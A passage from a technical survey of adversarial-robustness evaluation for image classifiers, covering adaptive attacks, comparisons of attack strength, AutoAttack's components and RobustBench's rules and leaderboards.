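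Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass all of it. Flaws may also be hard to notice, as with asymmetrical adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues thought that its authors had done everything right and at first expected the defence to survive. They found the faulty loss only by examining the attack's formula.

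Some researchers now include the checks when they evaluate a new defence. In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek B.S. and colleagues (2020) trained networks without adversarial examples, instead making them give similar logits for an image and a coarser version of it. They tested the networks following the guidelines from both Athalye and Carlini. This makes the known kinds of gradient masking less likely, but an attack that nobody has tried could still succeed.

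### Do new defences need adaptive attacks?

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model.

Existing attacks may not be enough to test a detector. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested flags images whose logits change unusually when it adds random noise. PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong answer, which makes its images easy to recognize. The defence's original paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Making PGD stronger in the usual way would only make the confidence more extreme. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, and averaged over the random noise. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the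 detector caught none of the images.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack does not guarantee a good evaluation either. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen defences. The original evaluations had often missed the weaknesses because they reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

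But most failures don't require such inventive attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that unmodified existing attacks have defeated many defences. Croce and Hein lowered dozens of published scores with a standard set of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also needed no new techniques. They reduced the accuracy of the ensemble diversity defence to 7% using ordinary PGD with better settings. Against a defence that compresses images before classifying them, they only had to include the compression when computing the gradient for an existing attack. That attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network.

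This evidence supports using standard attacks to screen defences, but it doesn't show what share of failures those attacks catch. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences they studied to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't representative. Some of the attacks also weren't entirely standard, because someone first had to read the defence's code and decide which parts the gradient should pass through.

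Testing a defence with many standard attacks can still miss a weakness. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke Sabre, a later defence that had been tested with FGSM, two kinds of PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack. In the same paper, Sabre's developers reply to criticism of these tests. They say they left out gradient-free attacks and random noise because their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks, and that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the best available attack for each image.

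The threat model is not a convincing reason to omit these attacks, because an attacker with full access to a model can also query it or add random noise. Carlini and colleagues say that a threat model must not restrict which method the attacker uses. The omitted attacks were also the most likely to reveal a problem with the gradients.

If a standard attack breaks a defence, the defence is not robust, however simple the attack. If the attack fails, that is convincing evidence of robustness only for defences similar to those on which researchers developed the attack, such as PGD-trained networks. Someone has to study a new kind of defence and try to break it, and few people do. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one paper re-tested earlier defences.

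## Whether each category has a single strongest attack

Assuming every attack runs with good settings, a benchmark can keep only one per category if the same attack is the strongest against most models. Three research groups have compared enough attacks to check this.

### Fifteen attacks in four access categories

Dong and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models with five white-box, four transfer, four score-based and two decision-based attacks. These 15 attacks use 12 algorithms, because three serve as both white-box and transfer attacks. The researchers left out PGD because it is very similar to BIM and often gives similar results.

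They considered accuracy at a single ε too narrow a measure, so they plotted two curves for each model and attack. One shows how accuracy falls as ε grows, and the other how it falls as the attack gets more steps or queries. They also reported accuracy at ε = 8/255 for the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks that they ran under the ℓ∞ norm. The strongest in each category were:

| Defence | White-box | Transfer | Score-based |
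|---|---|---|---|
| None | three attacks, 0.0% | BIM, 70.3% | three attacks, 0.0% |
| PGD training | BIM, 48.3% | DIM, 70.0% | NATTACK, 48.6% |
| TRADES | BIM, 56.8% | DIM, 70.5% | NATTACK, 55.8% |
| DeepDefense | three attacks, 0.0% | BIM and DIM, 58.8% | three attacks, 0.0% |
| Certified training | DeepFool, 32.9% | DIM, 55.3% | NATTACK, 33.1% |
| JPEG compression | DeepFool, 3.1% | BIM, 58.9% | NATTACK, 0.0% |
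| Random self-ensemble | BIM, 23.5% | MIM, 59.8% | NATTACK, 48.6% |
| Ensemble diversity | BIM, 12.2% | MIM, 70.4% | NATTACK, 2.4% |

MIM is BIM with momentum, so each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. DIM adds random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient computation. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. NATTACK needs only the model's output scores, and learns a distribution of changes that are likely to fool it. Among the defences, TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages its predictions.

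Judged by overall accuracy, these results seem to support keeping one attack per category. NATTACK led or tied on all eight models. In the white-box category, BIM led or tied on six models, and DeepFool led on the other two by only 1.4 and 0.1 points. The best transfer attack varied by model, but the best and worst were never more than 3.9 points apart. Using BIM for both the white-box and transfer categories would have overstated accuracy by at most 1.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. These totals, however, don't show whether BIM broke every image that the other attacks broke.

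The choice of attack matters much more among the score-based attacks. NES and SPSA estimate the gradient in much the same way, and random self-ensemble kept 79.7% accuracy under NES and 78.7% under SPSA, but 48.6% under NATTACK. It was the most robust of the eight models under NES, but under NATTACK it tied with PGD training and fell behind TRADES. Dong and colleagues think its random predictions made the estimated gradients useless.

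NATTACK also beat every white-box attack on TRADES, JPEG compression and ensemble diversity, by 1.0, 3.1 and 9.8 points respectively. White-box attacks should do at least as well as score-based ones. One reason they didn't may be that NATTACK could make up to 20,000 queries per image, while BIM took 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues found that PGD needed more and larger steps against ensemble diversity.

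The two decision-based attacks work only under the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ∞ benchmark built from these 15 attacks would include no decision-based attack. Dong and colleagues plot results for both but don't say which is stronger.

The best transfer attack also depends on the dataset. MIM and DIM were no better than BIM on CIFAR-10 but clearly stronger on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suggest that BIM overfits to the substitute model when images are large, so its perturbations fool that model but not others.

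Even under the same attack, which of two defences is more accurate can depend on the perturbation budget ε. TRADES was more accurate than PGD training under all 11 attacks at ε = 8/255. It was still more accurate under white-box attacks at ε = 0.05, but PGD training was more accurate at ε = 0.15, almost five times the usual budget of 8/255.

### Building 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

Dong and colleagues compared four or five attacks in most categories, so a stronger one could easily have been missing. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, searched more widely by taking known white-box attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They describe an attack by six choices:

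| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, two margin-based losses, or the true class's score alone |
| Saliency map, a rule for combining the gradients of several classes | two rules, or none |
| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Optimizer, which turns gradients into steps | four kinds |
| Random start | yes or no |
| Change of variables, which keeps inputs in the valid range without clipping | yes or no |

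The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values have changed. The choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, eight of which were already known.

The researchers ran these attacks on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four sets of records about phishing websites, network intrusions and malware. They attacked ordinary and PGD-trained networks for each dataset.

To compare attacks across budgets, they plotted the accuracy each one left and took the lowest value at each budget b:

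E(b) = min over A of Acc(f, A, b)

This lower envelope is the result an attacker would get by always picking the best attack for the budget. The area between an attack's own curve and the envelope measures how far that attack falls short. An attack that was strongest at every budget would have an area of zero, but none of the 576 attacks did.

The envelope uses one attack for all images at each budget, so it corresponds to the worst-attack score (50% for the ten invented images earlier) rather than the per-example worst case (20%). It shows whether the best attack changes with the budget, but not how much an attacker would gain by using different attacks on different images.

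The budget can also include computing time:

budget used = size of the change + θ · time

Sheatsley and colleagues varied θ from 0, where time doesn't count, to 2. They compared the attacks' rankings at different settings using rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

On MNIST, the ranking of attacks was fairly stable within a norm but not between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Counting time changed the ranking under ℓ0 and, more gradually, under ℓ2, but hardly at all under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ attacks that did well on MNIST also did well on Fashion-MNIST, and the same was true between the two network-intrusion datasets. The ranking on CIFAR-10 did not match the ranking on any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger inputs, which have 3,072 values, compared with 784 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

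Adversarial training changed the order even more in some cases. For ℓ2 budgets on MNIST, with time ignored, the ten best attacks on the undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the PGD-trained one. Ten attacks drawn at random would have a median rank of about 288. Choosing a representative attack at random would probably have worked better here than choosing one by testing attacks on the undefended network.

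The researchers also compared the parts in pairs, such as one loss against another on a given dataset. A change of variables was worse in all 86 comparisons where it made a statistically significant difference. A random start, which is the only difference between PGD and BIM, was better in 51 of 83, so it does not consistently help.

On PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat one of the margin-based losses in 96% of paired comparisons, 45 percentage points more than on ordinary networks. Sheatsley and colleagues think cross-entropy works well there because the networks were trained with the same loss. But Le and colleagues found a margin-based loss slightly stronger on their CIFAR-10 network, so cross-entropy isn't a reliable choice for every network.

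Which attack is strongest also depends on how strength is measured. A common measure is the budget an attack needs to push accuracy below 1%. On ordinary MNIST networks, the best ℓ2 attack among the new combinations needed half the budget of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), the best of the previously known attacks by this measure. DeepFool and FAB, which both look for small changes, counted as failures because they never got below 1%. They are excellent attacks by most other measures, since they removed nearly all the accuracy with almost no budget.

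The gains were smaller under ℓ∞, where the best new attack needed 8% less budget than the best known one. BIM and PGD ranked 40th and 49th of the 192 ℓ∞ attacks and needed 16% and 20% more budget than the best known attack. A benchmark that used PGD would therefore have missed stronger attacks, though not much stronger ones.

An attack with a small area does well over the whole range of budgets, but most benchmarks fix a single budget ε. Under ℓ0, for example, attacks with a random start used most of their budget immediately, so they did badly at small budgets. This weakness would not matter in a benchmark that tests only a large budget.

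### How AttackBench measures an attack

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) studied how much an attack's rank depends on its code and the computation it is allowed. They compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original developers. They ran them against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

Each attack can make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. An ordinary attack gets about 1,000 steps, because each step uses a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to compute a gradient. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software around the model returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which prevents further progress. The software also saves the best adversarial example found at any step, because some libraries return only the last one.

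For each image, the researchers recorded the smallest change with which an attack fooled the model. They also noted the smallest change found by any attack, which gives a best known result for that image. They then defined an attack's optimality on one model as

ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area of the best known results)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known results break every image. Each area lies under the curve of accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀. An optimality of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0% means it broke no images within ε₀. The overall score is the average over the models.

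As an example, suppose a model classifies four clean images correctly, so ρ = 1. Two attacks fool it with these changes, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 92% |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 77% |
| Best known | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.75 | 100% |

The best known results break all four images at a budget of 8, so ε₀ = 8. The area is the average of the four distances, with any distance above 8 counted as 8. For attack A, the area is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5. Its optimality is therefore (8 − 5) / (8 − 4.75), or 92%.

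Attack A has the higher optimality, but at ε = 8/255 it breaks three of the four images while B breaks all four, so a benchmark with that budget should choose B. The best known results combine the two attacks image by image, so they give the per-example worst case at every budget, unlike the envelope that Sheatsley and colleagues used.

### Leaders by norm and by model

These were the two best attacks under each norm, with their average optimality:

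| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and the ℓ1 row shows a variant designed for that norm. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. The other four attacks look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input.

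No attack leads under every norm. PDPGD came first under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 39.3% under ℓ0 on the same dataset. AttackBench shares some authors with σ-zero and DDN, so an independent replication would be useful, although the benchmark's code is public.

Whether the same attack is strongest on every model depends on which models are tested. Under ℓ0, σ-zero was strongest on all nine models. The four ImageNet models were all either undefended or adversarially trained, and DDN was strongest on all four under ℓ2, as was targeted APGD under ℓ∞. The five CIFAR-10 models had more varied defences, and under ℓ1 four different attacks were strongest on at least one of them. PDPGD had the best ℓ1 average on these models, though it was strongest on only one.

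Some attacks work well on one defence and fail almost completely on another. These are optimality scores under ℓ∞ on three of the CIFAR-10 models, with the source of the code in brackets:

| Attack | Certified training | Confidence-calibrated training | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (original) | 97.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.6% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| CW (AdvLib) | 77.0% | 0.6% | 81.4% |
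| CW (ART) | 69.2% | 61.7% | 57.9% |
| FGSM (Foolbox) | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% |

Confidence-calibrated training is a form of adversarial training meant to protect against attacks not used in training. Against a model trained this way, FAB nearly matched the best known results, while AdvLib's CW attack was almost useless. CW was far better than FAB against k-Winners-Take-All, whose loss jumps when the image changes slightly. FAB probably fails there because it treats the boundary between classes as locally flat.

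Both failures appear only when the size of the change is limited. Without a limit, FAB fooled k-Winners-Take-All on 99.9% of images and CW fooled the calibrated model on all of them, but only with changes much larger than necessary.

An average over models therefore depends heavily on which models are included. AdvLib's version of FAB averages 78% over the five CIFAR-10 models, but 98% when k-Winners-Take-All is excluded.

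The scores also bear on Dong and colleagues' decision to leave out PGD, since they show that BIM and PGD, as people run them, aren't always interchangeable. In the Foolbox library, BIM scored higher than PGD on all five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, by 3.8 to 11.6 points. Under ℓ∞, the gap was less than 2 points on the certified and calibrated models but 7.5 on k-Winners-Take-All. PGD's random start may not be the cause, because Cinà and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings, which can differ in other ways.

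### The same attack in different code

Two implementations of one attack can differ more than two different attacks. These are the optimality scores of APGD under ℓ2, using the original code and the version in ART, a widely used library:

| CIFAR-10 model | Original | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Certified training | 81.1% | 59.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 96.6% | 95.7% |
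| k-Winners-Take-All | 92.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 96.0% | 54.3% |

The ART version falls more than 40 points behind on the adversarially trained network in the last row, but a test on only the undefended network would show little wrong with it.

Cinà and colleagues explain a similar gap under ℓ1, where the original code averaged 90.9% and ART's version 26%. ART uses five random starts by default and the original uses one, and the extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. With more passes, the extra starts might have helped. Part of the gap also comes from the algorithm, because the 90.9% is for the variant designed for ℓ1. AdvLib's ordinary APGD averages about 81% on the same five models.

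The original code sometimes performs worse than a reimplementation. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used a margin-based loss, which may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the two versions scored within about two points of each other under ℓ∞.

Implementations also differ in how much computation each step takes. Some versions of FAB and CW compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. A limit on steps would not account for the extra pass, whereas a limit on passes leaves these versions with fewer steps. Some implementations also had bugs. For example, one library's version of DeepFool could crash while processing a batch of images.

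The limit on passes may also have lowered the ranking of attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD and PGD. Cinà and colleagues ran each of these at ten values of ε to find the smallest that worked, which left about 100 steps for each value. A benchmark that tests only ε = 8/255 could use all 1,000 steps at that value, which would probably help these attacks more than those that already search for the smallest change.

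### Choosing a representative

Which attack is strongest thus depends on the model, norm, budget and implementation. For undefended and adversarially trained ImageNet networks under ℓ∞, targeted APGD is a reasonable representative, provided the benchmark also fixes its loss, number of starts and code. No attack is a similarly reasonable choice for defences in general, because an otherwise excellent attack can be useless against an unusual model.

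Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the ALMA attack scored above 98% on the undefended and data-augmented models but only 37.6% on k-Winners-Take-All. Foolbox's version of DDN never scored below 83%, so it is the safer choice even where ALMA is slightly stronger. This is a reason to judge candidate attacks by their worst result over a varied set of defences as well as by their average.

Even a safe representative can miss errors. No attack in AttackBench reached an average of 100%, so for each attack, there were some images on which another attack needed a smaller change. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks.

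## AutoAttack and RobustBench

The most widely used combination of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could get an evaluation wrong, because each new defence required someone to choose the attack's settings again. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model and scores its four attacks by the per-example worst case:

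| Attack | Length | Weakness of PGD it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | The step size is fixed |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | The cross-entropy gradient can vanish |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | The search only raises a loss within a fixed budget |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | The search depends on gradients |

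AutoAttack contains three white-box attacks and one score-based attack, but no transfer or decision-based attacks, so it is not quite a benchmark with one attack per access category.

### APGD's automatic step size

PGD takes steps of one size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops improving after a few steps, so running it for longer adds little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of size 2ε, the full width of the budget, and halves them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these is true:

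- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, APGD goes back to the best point it has found. The early steps explore the whole budget, and the later ones refine the best result. The checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps explores for 220 steps before the first check.

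Each step also keeps part of the previous move:

z = P(xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

Here η is the current step size, and P projects the image back into the budget. In the earlier one-input example, BIM alternated between 0.08 and 0.12 forever. APGD's first step from the same original input would reach the edge of the budget at 0.4, where the model makes a mistake.

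Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The PGD versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum:

| Loss | Average accuracy, best PGD version | Average accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 |
| CW (margin) | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 |

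The automatic step size lowered average accuracy by one or two points. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the DLR loss lowered it by about five points, so the choice of loss mattered more. PGD did better mainly on defences that mask gradients, and mostly with steps of 2ε, which make it behave like a random search.

### The DLR loss

With logits zᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

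∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when p_y is close to 1, as it did for the Max-Mahalanobis defence, and rounding can then make it exactly zero. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large number, which doesn't change a single prediction.

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

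DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 is the third highest. The numerator is the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly, and is positive only if the model misclassifies it.

For example, suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the true class first. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Neither change affects the loss at any input, so neither affects its gradient with respect to the input. Under cross-entropy, the same rescaling moves the true class's probability from 0.86 to within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1, and the gradient vanishes. The CW loss doesn't flatten out like this, but its size still depends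 on the scale of the logits.

AutoAttack uses a version aimed at a target class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator now includes the fourth-highest logit. With the original denominator, the loss would equal exactly −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero and could not guide the attack. Because it uses the fourth-highest logit, this loss requires at least four classes.

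The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes, including the least likely one, which ILC would choose. On ImageNet, they are the nine most likely of the 999 wrong classes, whereas ILC would choose the least likely. On 35 of the 36 models outside MNIST, targeting these classes was stronger than running the untargeted DLR attack from five starts, by up to 12.5 points. This supports including a targeted attack that tries the easiest classes to reach in a benchmark.

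### FAB and Square Attack

FAB looks for the smallest change that moves an image into the target class, and the benchmark counts a success if that change is within ε. It treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat near the current image. Under that approximation, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is

(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_y − z_t)‖₁

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the true class leads by 0.6 and the entries add up to 30, changing every pixel value by 0.02, or about 5/255, should be enough. The boundary is not really flat, so FAB has to repeat the calculation as it moves. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so FAB is also unaffected by rescaling.

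The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's thousand classes. The targeted version uses gradients for only the true class and the target class.

Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It tries a random change to a square patch of the image and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so it can work when a model's gradients are useless.

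### Why Croce and Hein chose diverse attacks

Croce and Hein kept Square Attack in AutoAttack because some models make one attack fail badly while another works, and because attacks with similar overall success can break different images. A designer who chose attacks by their average strength on CIFAR-10 would probably drop it. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack but 44.28% under the targeted DLR attack.

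These are accuracies on some of the models they tested, all on CIFAR-10 except the last:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
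| Jacobian regularization | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.02 | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| Training on generated attacks (MNIST) | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack was the strongest. On the ensemble diversity network, Square Attack broke few images and the other three broke nearly all. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

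A network trained with bilateral adversarial training shows how attacks of similar strength can break different images. It had 29.10% accuracy under FAB and 29.73% under targeted DLR, but 26.93% under all four attacks combined. FAB therefore missed 217 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that at least one of the other three attacks broke.

On 40 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the best single attack brought robust accuracy to within 0.3 points of the result from all four AutoAttack attacks together. But no single attack was best on every model. APGD with the targeted DLR loss was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while Square Attack usually was on MNIST.

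In the same results, using only one attack per category, targeted DLR for the gradient attacks and Square Attack for the score-based ones, would have raised the scores by at most 0.3 points on those 40 models and by at most 4.3 points on any of the 49. The choice of gradient attack matters, because with cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack, the Max-Mahalanobis network could have scored as much as 35.8% instead of zero.

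### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 deterministic models, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure for 13 and more than 30 points below it for eight. Only one model did not score lower than reported. It scored 52.84%, compared with a reported 52.81%, but its developers had obtained the reported figure with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, which takes far more computation than the re-test.

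AutoAttack, a general test with fixed settings, lowered accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%. This is 0.67 points below the result of DAA, an attack that researchers had tried out on that particular network and that led its public contest in August 2018.

The re-test changed the ranking of defences much more than a three-point drop suggests. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. A network trained with adversarial interpolation had the highest accuracy in the original papers (68.7%), and the bilateral adversarial training network had the second highest (66.9%). They ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack, both below Mądry and colleagues' network. An adversarially trained network that had used extra unlabelled images ranked first there (59.53%).

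APGD's better step size doesn't help much if the loss is wrong for the model. A benchmark with only cross-entropy APGD would have ranked the Max-Mahalanobis network first, with 89.48% robust accuracy, although the full ensemble made it misclassify every image. Adversarial interpolation would have ranked second.

Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack for nine models that make random choices. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and dropped FAB, because FAB stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the error. This version lowered all nine reported scores, seven of them by more than 10 points. APGD with the cross-entropy loss was usually the strongest attack on these models, even though it had the worst single failure on deterministic models. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the first error, so the error is more likely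 to persist when the model makes new random choices.

Verification gives some evidence of how close AutoAttack's estimates are to true robust accuracy. One MNIST network had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. This network was trained to be easy to verify, so the result may not apply to other networks.

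### How RobustBench works

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It has separate leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. The team runs the evaluation itself, and anyone submitting a model must have a public paper and share the trained network. Croce and colleagues give a reason for each of their three admission rules:

- The model's gradients must generally not be zero. Otherwise, the test would have to rely on weaker gradient-free attacks or on a substitute gradient made for that defence.
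- The model must give the same answer every time. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also requires a different definition of robust accuracy.
- The model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

RobustBench says that defences breaking its rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Its maintainers plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for such defences.

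AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of some admissible models, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reach. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one.

The leaderboard also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other valid attack, and ranks models by it. Outside researchers can submit adaptive attacks.

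In April 2026, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million synthetic images, ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list with 73.71% robust accuracy. The leader in late 2020 had 65.87%. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99 on the 2026 list.

These were the leading scores on four of the leaderboards in April and May 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
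|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The first of these entries comes from a 2024 paper, so the CIFAR-10 record had stood for well over a year.

### Overfitting to a fixed test

Developers know which four attacks their models will face, so they may end up with defences that stop those attacks and little else. Croce and colleagues give this risk as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks.

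On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, attacks outside AutoAttack have brought the best known accuracy of 16 of the 99 entries below their AutoAttack score. For 11 of these, the developers had added MultiTargeted, another gradient attack, to AutoAttack, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. All 11 are adversarially trained networks, so adding one more gradient attack seems to lower accuracy very little on such models.

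Four entries fell by more than two points. One was k-Winners-Take-All, and the other three added a new component to a network already on the leaderboard. RobustBench lists a similar case on CIFAR-100:

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
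| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, the network with the added component seemed more robust than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust under an adaptive attack. For MeanSparse, which simplifies the network's internal features, the attackers ran APGD with a substitute for the component's gradient. For Stable Neural ODE, they ran APGD on the original network and transferred the resulting images to the modified one, an attack that AutoAttack doesn't include.

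Without the adaptive attack, MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by 1.57 points. AutoAttack appears to have issued its warning for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE but not for MeanSparse, so a score without a warning may still be unreliable. If an entry has no lower score listed, the leaderboard also doesn't show whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack on it.

RobustBench's claims have become more cautious. On its early website, the developers argued that one can estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if the models meet certain restrictions. In the later documentation, Croce and colleagues say "mostly without adaptive attacks" and describe adaptive attacks and AutoAttack as complementary.

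Attacks can also overfit to the defences they are tested on. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and that the three best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network were only a few hundredths of a point apart. They offer their collection of more than 80 models partly as a broader test for new attacks.

### Budget and image size

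Lorenz and colleagues, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack would rarely succeed in practice because a simple detector can recognize its images. The detector measures the strength of each frequency in an image, or in the network's internal responses to it, and passes these measurements to a standard classifier. They then multiply an attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector misses.

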